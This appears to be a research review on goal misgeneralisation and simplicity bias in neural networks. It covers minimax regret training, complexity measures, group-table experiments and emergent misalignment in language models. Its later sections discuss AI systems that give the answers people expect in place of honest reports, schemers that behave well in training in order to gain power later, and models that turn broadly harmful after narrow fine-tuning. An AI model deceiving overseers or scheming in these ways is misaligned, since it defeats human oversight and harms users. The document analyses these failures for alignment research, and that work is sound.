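Brown and Young studied the bias directly by training agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Training levels that contain only a red cross cannot separate "go to crosses" from "go to red things", so they then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, in contrast to the agent that preferred the yellow gem. The ranking also depended on the particular shape and colour. In a model fitted to the agents' choices, crosses had a strength of 8.9, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Agents trained on one object and later on another were still attracted to features of the first. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same levels and still generalise differently because of what they learned earlier.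 Each training sequence was run only once, so these experiments provide little evidence of how much chance alone would change the outcome.

### Minimax regret training

If distinguishing levels are too rare to affect ordinary training, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often. A policy's *regret* on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Running right has almost no regret when the coin is at the end and a great deal when it is on a ledge. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

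choose the policy π that minimises the maximum, over all levels θ, of regret(π, θ)

In practice, the agent trains against an *adversary*, a procedure that selects training levels on which the agent's regret is high. As long as the agent ignores the coin, its regret is high on levels where the coin has been moved, so the adversary keeps selecting them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this objective. A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. Its average return is therefore within ε of the best under every deployment distribution over those levels, whatever α and β are. With ε = 0.02, it loses at most 0.02 in deployment, whereas the policy in the earlier example could lose more than 0.45. If the adversary is imperfect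 but always comes within η of the highest regret available, the loss is at most ε + η.

Maximising the worst-case return instead of minimising regret fails because the adversary can choose unsolvable levels. When the researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner, levels with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's selection for most values of α, and the agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero on unsolvable levels.

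The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose some levels hide a coin behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong door ends the level. No policy can keep its maximum regret on these levels below about 0.5, so a policy with a regret of 0.4 on levels with a displaced coin could still count as a minimax solution. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the adversary will then select only levels on which regret cannot fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective like the one Beukman and colleagues proposed could solve this.

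### Where practical versions fail

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical adversaries. *Prioritised level replay* samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. *ACCEL* does the same but also randomly edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could make slightly varied copies of distinguishing levels but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

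Each adversary also needs an estimate of regret, because the best possible return is usually unknown. One estimate subtracted the agent's current average return from the highest return it had ever achieved on the level. The other used the exact best return, which a search algorithm could calculate in these small mazes but which would be unavailable in most real tasks.

Both adversaries did better than ordinary training in most settings. In Cheese in the Corner, they prevented misgeneralisation at α = 1% with either estimate, while ordinary training needed an α of about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments even at α = 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. Some agents still had blind spots, particular squares where they failed to reach the cheese.

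The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels there have only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9, but the agent's highest return so far and its current average are both 0.4. Its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 0.5, so the adversary passes over a level that would have corrected the agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also describes the opposite error, in which an adversary concentrates on levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness.

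Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that replay methods also fail as environments grow, because random sampling seldom produces the difficult levels. They proposed building each level while the agent explores it, and estimating regret from the critic's predictions of future reward. If the critic predicts a high return at some point in a run and the agent then does badly, the gap suggests that a better policy could have done well. The new estimate no longer requires the agent to have achieved a high return on that level, and it improved performance across the methods they tested.

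Mead and colleagues studied whether agents could solve difficult levels, not whether they pursued the intended goal, and two features of their method could cause problems when the intended goal is the concern. First, the CoinRun critic had itself learned a proxy and gave almost the same forecast with or without a coin, so a critic like that would not register a missed coin as a loss. Second, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting training on impossible levels, so a level on which the agent had always run past the coin would also score zero.

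Replay alone cannot help when α is 0, because there are no distinguishing levels to replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation in that case if its edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese. Someone first has to allow edits to change the cheese's position.

### Access to distinguishing levels and correct rewards

All these remedies assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they find them. This is easy in a maze, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that simulators and learned models of the world already let developers train agents in a very wide range of situations. But if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, a perfect proxy-seeker has zero regret on all of them, and even an ideal adversary has no distinguishing level to select. The researchers suggest that these cases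 may need other methods, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

The remedies also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always there. An agent that runs to the right would then have no regret when the coin was moved. An agent that stopped to collect the coin would lose time and have higher regret, so minimax regret training would push it towards the proxy. Designers are most likely to make such mistakes in situations they did not think of, and an adversary that searches for high regret can select those situations for training.

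## The argument that the simplest completion wins

The complexity claim is a general account of the inductive bias that decides between goals when the training data cannot. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Several completions fit the training data equally well.
2. Learning favours simpler completions over more complex ones.
3. Researchers can rank completions by complexity before they see which one a system learns.
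4. Therefore the system learns the simplest completion that fits, and the ranking predicts which one that is.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Learning could favour the simplest completion and still usually pick another, just as a loaded die can favour six and still land on other numbers most of the time. The conclusion would follow only if premise 2 were the much stronger claim that learning always picks the simplest completion.

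### Description length

The best-known measure for ranking completions is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K(f) for a function f. It is counted in bits and depends on the language of the shortest program. A program in one language will run in another if someone adds an interpreter, so for any two languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(f) − K_V(f)| ≤ c, for every function f

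Theorists often ignore c because it matters less as programs get longer, but it can determine which of two particular completions is shorter. Suppose "move right" takes 30 bits in one language and "go to the coin" takes 50. In a language with a built-in command for finding coins, "go to the coin" might take only 10. Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* examines such arguments, finds it unclear when these constants can safely be left out. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that on finite data one could choose a language to match any notion of simplicity.

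No algorithm can compute description length for every function, so experiments use stand-ins. A common one is how far a compression program can shrink a list of the function's outputs.

### Weight norm

*Weight norm* measures the size of a network's parameters, for instance as the sum of their squares. Many developers train with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly after each update and so pushes the network towards a small norm.

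Musat proves a link between this measure and description length. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers over and over, with parameters restricted to evenly spaced values. If the norm is measured in units of that spacing, the smallest norm with which such a network can compute f is approximately

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the approximation improves as K(f) grows. A function with a description length of a million bits needs a norm of about 50,000, and one of two million bits needs about 96,000.

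The theorem is too coarse to rank functions of similar complexity. If two functions each take about a million bits to describe and differ by only 20 bits, either could have the smaller minimum norm. The theorem also concerns the best possible network, which training may never find. Musat's preliminary work suggests that networks drawn at random from the usual distributions of weights would not favour short programs in the same way.

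### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by how precisely the parameters have to be set. Take a trained network and consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is within ε of the trained network's loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of that set. In the simplest case, as ε shrinks,

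V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², for two parameters w₁ and w₂, then λ at the minimum is 1, and halving ε halves the volume. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼ and halving ε leaves 84% of the volume. Roughly speaking, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the parameters well enough to halve an error that is already small. A lower value means a simpler solution.

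The coefficient depends on the training distribution, so changing the data can change the ranking of two completions. It is also defined for a parameter setting in a particular network, so the same function can have a high coefficient in one network and a low one in another.

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth power. The coefficient of each power is a product of parameters, with more parameters for higher powers. If the only training point maps 1 to 1, x² and x⁴ both fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient because more changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged, even though x² looks simpler.

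Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, was not sure that this example worked, but agreed that some learner would show the mismatch. He replied that the two measures concern different things. Description length measures how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch, while the learning coefficient measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model. Skalse still expected the two to go together in real neural networks. They disagreed about whether the theory of the learning coefficient gives any reason to expect this, and Murfet largely conceded that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well.

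### Simplicity by definition

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to some description-length function. To see why, let P(f) be the probability that a learner gives to f before it sees any data, and define

L(f) = −log₂ P(f)

Under this measure, whatever functions the learner favours count as short, so even a learner with a built-in bias towards coins would count as having a simplicity bias. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". Premise 2 is informative about learning only if the measure of complexity is independent of the learner's own preferences.

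### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, meet that condition. They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a function's complexity by applying Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, to its list of 128 outputs.

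They then set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's probability fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so ten extra bits of complexity made any one function about a thousand times less likely. This is good evidence for premise 2, since the compression method uses no information about neural networks.

Next they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

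The same experiments are evidence against the conclusion in step 4. A network trained on the same data from 1,000 random starting settings converged on many different functions. In the networks with the stronger bias, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, so the bias often led to a completion that was too simple.

The spread arises partly because the number of functions grows with complexity about as fast as the probability of each one falls. There are roughly a thousand times as many functions at 40 bits as at 30, each a thousand times less likely, so a random network is about as likely to compute some 40-bit function as some 30-bit one. The bias towards simple functions therefore does little more than offset the larger number of complex ones. This matters for goals too, because if "go to the coin" is more complex than "move right" but a network can implement it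 in many slightly different versions, the probabilities of those versions add up.

The bias also depended on the range of the initial parameters. Mingard and colleagues drew these from a wider range in networks with one particular activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output). The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but these networks typically learned functions more complex than the target and generalised much worse on simple targets. They had the same architecture and data as the others, so under this measure complexity alone did not determine the outcome. With the more common ReLU activation, the starting range made little difference. Mingard and colleagues describe simplicity as one of many inductive biases that networks probably have.

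A simplicity bias may not lead to correct answers on new inputs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory's proof connecting simplicity with generalisation concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations of neural networks appeal to the simplicity of an individual model, and no such proof covers that. The paper also reports an argument that the bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not learning from tables of data.

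### The trade-off between complexity and evidence

Premise 1 fails as soon as the training data contain distinguishing inputs, because the completions then no longer fit equally well. An idealised Bayesian learner shows how much evidence it takes to overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose it gives each completion h a starting probability of

2^(−L(h))

where L(h) is description length in bits. Let D(h) be the *data cost*, which is −log₂ of the probability that h gives to the training answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of h after training is proportional to

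2^(−L(h)) × 2^(−D(h)) = 2^(−(L(h) + D(h)))

The learner therefore favours the completion with the smallest total of description length and data cost.

Let the proxy completion be K bits shorter than the intended one. The two give the same probabilities on ordinary inputs, so those costs cancel. On each of m distinguishing inputs, the proxy pays c bits more than the intended completion. The odds after training are then

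intended : proxy = 2^(cm − K) : 1

The proxy wins if cm is less than K and loses if it is greater. A penalty of one bit means the proxy gives the right answer a probability of ½ where the intended completion gives it a probability of 1.

With K = 20, c = 1 and 100,000 training examples, the two completions are equally likely when 20 examples (0.02%) are distinguishing. If only 0.01% are distinguishing (10 examples), the proxy loses 10 bits of its 20-bit advantage and is still favoured by about 1,000 to 1. If 0.1% are distinguishing (100 examples), the intended completion is ahead by 80 bits, or about 10²⁴ to 1.

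For this learner, the share of distinguishing inputs matters only through its effect on their number. With a million examples, a share of 0.01% would be enough, because it amounts to 100 inputs. The probability the proxy assigns to the right answer on those inputs also matters. If that probability is one in a thousand, the proxy loses about 10 bits on each input, so three of them outweigh its 20-bit advantage. If the probability is zero, a single input rules the proxy out.

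Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive the same trade-off by treating learning as data compression. They also point out that more data from the same source can make the learner less likely to behave as intended in a new environment. For example, a third completion might be 500 bits longer than the intended one but save 0.01 bits per example by using a quirk of the training environment. If distinguishing inputs make up 0.1% of the data, the learner switches from the proxy to the intended completion at 20,000 examples, then to the third completion at 50,000.

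With the local learning coefficient, the price of complexity rises with the amount of data. Lau and colleagues give the total cost of a solution for n examples as approximately

n × loss + λ log n

If two solutions differ by 10 in λ, the more complex one has an extra penalty of 166 bits at 100,000 examples. The 100 distinguishing inputs that easily outweighed a 20-bit difference in description length would not outweigh this penalty.

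Real training can be far less efficient than the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice still headed for the corner after ordinary training in which 1% of levels were distinguishing, or roughly two million of the 200 million steps. This may be partly because reinforcement learning does not show the agent the right action, so a mouse that finds no reward in the corner learns little about where the cheese is.

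### Honest answers and predicted answers

CoinRun's designers could always move the coin to test which behaviour an agent had learned. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case where people cannot label the inputs that would distinguish the possible behaviours. Someone trains an AI system to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to the owner's account. The training data includes answers only to questions that people can answer reliably.

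One policy that fits these answers is to report honestly what the system has worked out, and another is to predict what a person would say. They give different answers when a person would be wrong. For example, if the system has worked out that somebody is blackmailing Alice, but a person looking at the same evidence would not notice, only the honest policy mentions the blackmail. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the later names for these policies, "direct translator" and "human simulator".

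Christiano says many machine-learning researchers expect honesty to win. "Answer as well as you can" does sound like the simpler rule, but he gives two main reasons for doubt.

A system whose task involves people already has to predict them. The human-predicting policy can reuse that machinery, whereas the honest policy may need new machinery to translate the system's internal concepts into ordinary language. Christiano's illustrative figures are a trillion bits for a world model that both policies share, plus 1,000 bits to predict human answers or 10,000 to translate honestly. In this example, the honest policy is longer by K = 9,000 bits. If each training question that people usually get wrong but the data answer correctly gives one bit of evidence for the honest policy, the ideal learner would need more than 9,000 such questions to select it.

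The other reason is that the training answers will contain mistakes, which a policy that predicts people can reproduce and an honest policy will not. Suppose, generously, that the honest policy is simpler by 20 bits. If 0.1% of 100,000 training answers are predictable human errors, and the honest policy needs one extra bit to encode each, its total is 80 bits longer. The gap grows with more answers of the same quality, so enough of them will outweigh even a strong bias towards honesty.

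Changing the training signal does not obviously help. Christiano notes that a system can learn to produce whatever scores well, however it is scored, and that this policy will diverge from honesty wherever people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in a formal model in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Correct feedback can give a system an incentive to answer honestly under some conditions, but a natural way for the system to generalise is to give answers that people would judge to be true.

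*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to use a language model's own knowledge of what better oversight would look like. It trains the model at several levels of oversight quality and states the level in the input, so that the model might answer in deployment as an ideal evaluator would want. The ideal level is higher than any used in training, so success still depends on which completion the model has learned.

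### The proposed translation experiments

Christiano proposed a way to study the problem using questions whose answers some people can check. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* starts from a language model that has read a lot of English and French but few translations. The experimenters pretend that nobody can judge the tone of a French sentence. They fine-tune the model to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words, then ask it whether the writer sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers grade the answers. Tone helps predict the next word, so the model must know something about it. A wrong answer would therefore suggest that the model has not learned to report what it knows.

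Christiano suggested comparing models fine-tuned with and without the held-out category, since some categories are harder than others. The number of categories should stay small, around three to five, because the real problem has only a few big jumps, such as the one from questions people can answer with careful thought to questions nobody can answer.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough, and proposed adding a reward for plausible answers in the third. Someone who knows no French can still tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" does not answer the question of whether the writer is angry or sad. Further checks could compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, or ask about the same phrase in several contexts. The policies that passed these checks would either tell the truth or make things up convincingly. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive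 result at about 50%.

A positive result would be weaker evidence than it looks. The text that language models learn from contains honest explanations of French but little convincing nonsense about it, so pretraining may favour honesty here, which it could not do for questions beyond all human knowledge. Christiano suggested that a fairer test would use a game such as Go or StarCraft and a system that has never read about it. A negative result would be ambiguous too. Christiano did not expect models of the time, such as GPT-3, to learn the human-predicting policy, and thought that more ordinary failures of generalisation would appear first.

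In the comments on the post, a sceptical reader gave the experiments a better than 80% chance of failing. The reader expected plausibility training to make errors harder to spot without removing them. Christiano replied that each added check rules out more bad policies, and that the remaining policies might be isolated from one another. Telling the truth would then only have to be the easiest of them to learn. The reader disagreed, arguing that complete honesty, a coherent but often inaccurate policy, and every level of accuracy in between would all pass the checks. Christiano doubted that the inaccurate policies were available, because staying coherent under questioning takes a good understanding of what the words mean to people.

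Predicting what people would say is a concrete example that supports the reader's side. A model could answer like a first-year student of French, a translator, or a panel of linguists. Each set of answers could be fairly coherent, and each would be more accurate than the one before. Checks strict enough to reject the student's answers might still accept the panel's, including the wrong ones. Christiano's picture is more convincing for errors that don't come from predicting people, because a policy that tells the truth nine times in ten and invents a falsehood the tenth time needs extra machinery to keep its answers consistent.

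### Simplicity and scheming

Carlsmith considers whether simplicity favours *schemers*, systems that behave well in training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so training could settle on whichever such goal is simplest. Only a much narrower set of goals would make a system honest and helpful.

Carlsmith thinks schemers probably do have simpler goals but that the difference may be tiny. A capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty anyway, in order to understand people and its own training. The only extra complexity comes from making one of those concepts the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters, one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Scheming also takes extra reasoning about when to behave well, which might cancel out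 the advantage of a simpler goal.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why learning favours simplicity. Carlsmith's preferred explanation is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward, and 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if the probability of training picking a completion halves with each extra bit in its description, as in the idealised Bayesian learner, a 50-bit difference gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of the simpler of two goals that fit the data equally well. Mingard and colleagues' results are some evidence for the second explanation, though they come from small networks and yes-or-no functions.

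Taken literally, the second picture has odd consequences. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a system trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, even though hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they leave out the path training takes from one network to the next.

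## Experiments in which two completions fit the same data

A direct test of the complexity claim starts with two known completions that both fit every training example. The experimenters then train many networks on those examples and measure the complexity of what each one learned. Multiplication tables suit this well, because anyone can work out each completion's answer to every input.

### Two multiplication tables that agree on half their entries

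The tables in this experiment come from *groups*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, subject to a few conditions. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition, with 9 + 5 = 2. The table of all such sums has 144 entries.

The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row. Two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other. Half of the 120 are *even*, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them, and these 60 form a smaller group called A5. The alternative group, A5×Z2, also has 120 elements, each made up of an even rearrangement and a switch that is either on or off.

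The elements of S5 also correspond to an even rearrangement plus a switch, so the two tables can share row and column labels. Their entries can differ only when the first element's switch is on. In that case, A5×Z2 still combines the two rearrangements as usual, but S5 first swaps the numbers 1 and 2 in the instructions for the second rearrangement. If those instructions cycle the cards in places 1, 2 and 3, the swap reverses the cycle and the entries differ. If they move only the cards in places 3, 4 and 5, the swap has no effect and the entries match.

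The tables therefore agree on every entry where the first switch is off, which is half of the entries. They also agree on a tenth of the other half, because the trade leaves 6 of the 60 even rearrangements unchanged. In total, they agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 entries, or 55%.

The researchers trained small networks, each with one hidden layer, on exactly those 7,920 entries. The training set contained none of the distinguishing inputs, which make up the other 6,480 entries. It was still large enough in principle, since earlier work had found that such a network can work out the rest of a group's table from a random 40% of it. A network typically memorises the training entries first and starts to get unseen entries right only much later, which is known as *grokking*.

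### Which table the networks learned

The researchers repeated the experiment with other pairs of groups. One pair, S4 and A4×Z2, is the four-card equivalent of the original pair. In each of the remaining pairs, at least one group is *commutative*, meaning that the order in which two elements combine does not affect the result.

| Pair of groups | Entries that agree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5×Z2 | 55% | of 100 networks, about 90% learned neither table, 4% S5 and 6% A5×Z2 |
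| S4 and A4×Z2 | 58% | of 10,000 networks, 93% learned neither table, 6.5% S4 and 0.5% A4×Z2 |
| Z48×Z2 (commutative) and a non-commutative relative | 75% | networks learned only the commutative table |
| Z100 and Z50×Z2 (both commutative) | 51% | no network learned either table |

Four networks against six is too small a difference to show a preference. The S4 result is much firmer, with about 650 networks learning one table and 50 the other. Within each pair, the networks had the same architecture and data and differed only in their random starting parameters. If learning always arrived at the least complex completion, the networks would not have split three ways.

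The networks that learned neither table probably did more than memorise the training entries, which is how the researchers described most of them. When trained on a random 60% of the entries on which S5 and A5×Z2 agree, all the networks, including those that learned neither table, got the other agreed entries right as well. On the 6,480 entries where the tables disagree, the networks that learned neither gave widely varying answers that were generally not a mixture of the two. There are about 10¹³⁴⁷³ ways to fill in those entries, and the experimenters had in mind only the two that give familiar groups.

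The commutative table's success in the third pair fits the idea that networks prefer simple groups, but the researchers could not find a measure of a group's own complexity that always predicted which table networks would learn more often. One candidate used the sizes of the blocks that a group breaks down into under a standard method. A commutative group has only blocks of size 1, and larger blocks suggest a more complicated table. S4 has blocks of sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while A4×Z2 has six of size 1 and two of size 3. Raising each size to the power 2.5 and adding the results gives about 39 for S4 and 37 for A4×Z2. A4×Z2 is slightly simpler by this measure, yet networks learned S4 far more often.

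Other natural measures fail more badly, including the number of terms a table needs when written as a polynomial. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the row, column and answer labels of the addition table for a 97-hour clock. One shuffled table needs 9,118 terms, about as many as a table assembled at random. Networks still learned the shuffled tables as they learned plain addition, with a median accuracy of 100% on unseen entries. On the random tables, their accuracy ended up below chance.

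Weight norm does better in theory. Gu and colleagues prove that, for large commutative groups, the networks with the smallest weight norm that fit a random sample of the group's table will almost certainly get nearly all the remaining entries right. Whether this also holds for non-commutative groups is an open question. However, the theorem applies only to random samples, and the entries on which two tables agree are not a random sample of either. For example, the theorem covers random samples from the tables for Z100 and Z50×Z2, but a network trained on the entries they share cannot complete both tables correctly. Networks learned neither of these two tables, and the original researchers suspected this was because some answers were more common than others in the training set.

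### Complexity measured after training

At the end of training, the researchers recorded the training loss, weight norm and local learning coefficient of each of the 10,000 networks trained on the S4 pair. The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. All three quantities were somewhat predictive of what a network had learned. Networks that learned S4 tended to have low values of all three. Networks that learned A4×Z2 tended to have a higher loss and a higher coefficient, but both were still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither table. However, many networks that learned neither table also had a low loss and a low coefficient, perhaps because they had learned some other simple rule.

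The experiment could not separate the effects of training loss, the local learning coefficient and weight norm, because loss correlated strongly with the coefficient and moderately with weight norm. Networks with a low coefficient therefore usually fitted the data more closely too. Loss can differ even between networks that get every training entry right, because it also depends on how much probability they give to the right answer. The networks may have learned S4 over the alternative because it is simpler, or because they could fit it better. The researchers found the correlation between loss and the coefficient surprising and suspected that it was peculiar to small networks trained on groups. Within a single training run, by contrast, the coefficient more often rises as the loss falls.

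These measurements also came from trained networks. They help identify which table a network has learned, but the argument for simplicity depends on a ranking that can be made before training.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, separate the solution that a Bayesian learner would favour from the one that training reaches. For two solutions with equal loss on n examples, whose local learning coefficients differ by Δλ, the λ log n penalty gives odds in favour of the lower one of roughly

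n^Δλ : 1

S4 and A4×Z2 share 336 entries, so a difference of 1 would give odds of about 336 to 1. The observed odds of 13 to 1 correspond to a difference of less than 0.5. Cullen and colleagues argue that in real training, how a network moves from one solution to another depends on the optimisation process, so it may stay for a long time in a solution that the Bayesian learner would reject.

### How the training path affects the outcome

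To find out when a network's outcome became fixed, the researchers made small random changes to its parameters at various points in training and then let training continue. The outcome was not fixed at the start, but became fixed well before it showed in the network's answers to disputed entries. One network moved towards A5×Z2 at around step 600 before returning to S5.

In another test, they first trained networks on random samples of the whole S5 table, so that the networks reliably learned it. They then continued training them on only the entries that S5 shares with A5×Z2. About 7% of the networks partly lost the S5 table while still getting every shared entry right, and a few of these later recovered it. Networks that had first learned A5×Z2 partly lost it at a similar rate, 8%. If training always moved networks towards the simpler table, one table should have been lost much more often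 than the other. Most networks kept the completion they had already learned, which also fit the new data.

The essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* offers an alternative to the simplicity account. It argues that training takes whatever improvement is easiest to learn next, and that the result need not be the simplest solution overall. Suppose one solution works only if 20 yes-or-no settings are all right at once, while another has two parts with 10 settings each, and each part is useful by itself. Guessing all 20 settings together takes about a million tries, but guessing each set of 10 separately takes only about 2,000 in total, so the second solution is much easier to find even though both have 20 settings.

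In the essay's experiment, a network learned to label images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern indicated the same label, so the network could have relied on either one, but it learned to use both. This shows that networks do not always choose between completions. When the digit and the pattern disagree, the output may depend on how much each one influences the network.

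A network's architecture also affects which rule it learns. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a classification task that a network can solve with either a counting rule or a hierarchical rule. With strings of brackets, for example, a counting rule might check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and a hierarchical rule might check that each pair closes in the right order. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, always learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, learned different rules depending on their random starting weights and training settings. A single ranking of the rules, applied to every kind of network, could not explain both results.

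### Narrow and general harm in language models

Language models provide a similar case on a much larger scale. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one subject. Suppose every fine-tuning example is a medical question with a bad answer. One completion is the *narrow solution*, in which the model gives bad medical advice but behaves normally otherwise. Another is the *general solution*, in which it gives harmful answers on any subject. The two differ only on questions outside medicine.

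In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why models tend to learn the general solution. Experts had failed to predict this tendency in a pre-registered survey. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones.

To obtain the narrow solution, the team penalised changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. They had another language model rewrite each medical example as a similar one on a different subject, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. They then trained the model to minimise

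loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

The *KL divergence* measures how far the fine-tuned model's word probabilities are from the original model's. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no harmful answers to the general test questions. So the network could represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training did not find it.

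A weaker penalty could suppress the general solution without preventing models from learning it. Some models gave no harmful answers to the general questions at first, but did so when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to the parameters.

The effect of the penalty also depends on which data it is applied to. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) applied a KL penalty to the harmful training examples themselves. In a smaller model trained on medical data, this reduced harmful answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%. Because the penalty also limits learning of the narrow behaviour in those examples, bad medical advice fell too, from 51.7% to 35.8%.

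### Efficiency and stability of the two solutions

Soligo's team compared narrow and general solutions in three set-ups. In one, they fine-tuned a single list of numbers that is added to the model's internal activations. In the other two, they fine-tuned an adapter, which is a set of extra parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. The adapter was small in one of these set-ups and larger in the other.

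They called a solution *efficient* if it achieved a low loss with a small parameter norm. To measure this, they scaled each solution's learned parameters up and down and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The general solution reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow one, and usually at a smaller norm.

*Stability* meant resistance to random changes. If x stands for the learned parameters and y for random noise at right angles to x, the altered parameters were

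x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

When x and y are equally long, this changes the parameters' direction but not their overall size, and a larger ε changes the direction more. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level.

The team then removed the penalty from models that had learned the narrow solution and continued training them on bad medical advice alone. The models reverted to the general solution. This result was stronger than in the group experiment, where over 90% of the networks kept their existing table after the data stopped favouring it.

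One likely reason is that the training data still favoured the general solution, which had a lower loss on the medical examples. The argument for simplicity assumes that both solutions fit the data equally well. A reader of the team's early results objected that the comparison was biased, because the narrow solution had to satisfy an extra penalty, which anyone would expect to worsen its fit. The reversion partly answers this objection. Once the penalty was removed, training could have improved the narrow solution while keeping it narrow, but it moved the model to the general one.

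Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule during fine-tuning. They trained one model on risky financial advice and found no run that was clearly less harmful on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their tests across models and subjects, harm on general questions increased as training loss fell. A solution that limits the harm to the training subject might still exist at an equally low loss, because changing the learning-rate schedule is only one way to alter the course of training.

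### Conditions that sometimes misfire

A model that gave harmful answers everywhere did better on medical questions than one trained to give them only there. One of the researchers suggested that this is because the narrow solution needs a condition, roughly "if the question is medical", which sometimes misfires. The standard loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few misfires can outweigh many small gains.

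For example, suppose the general solution always gives the bad training answer a probability of 90%, for a loss of about 0.15 bits per question. The narrow solution gives it 95% on 97% of questions, for a loss of about 0.07 bits. On the other 3%, its condition misfires and the probability drops to 0.1%, for a loss of about 10 bits. The narrow solution's average loss is then about 0.37 bits, more than twice that of the general solution, although it does better on most questions.

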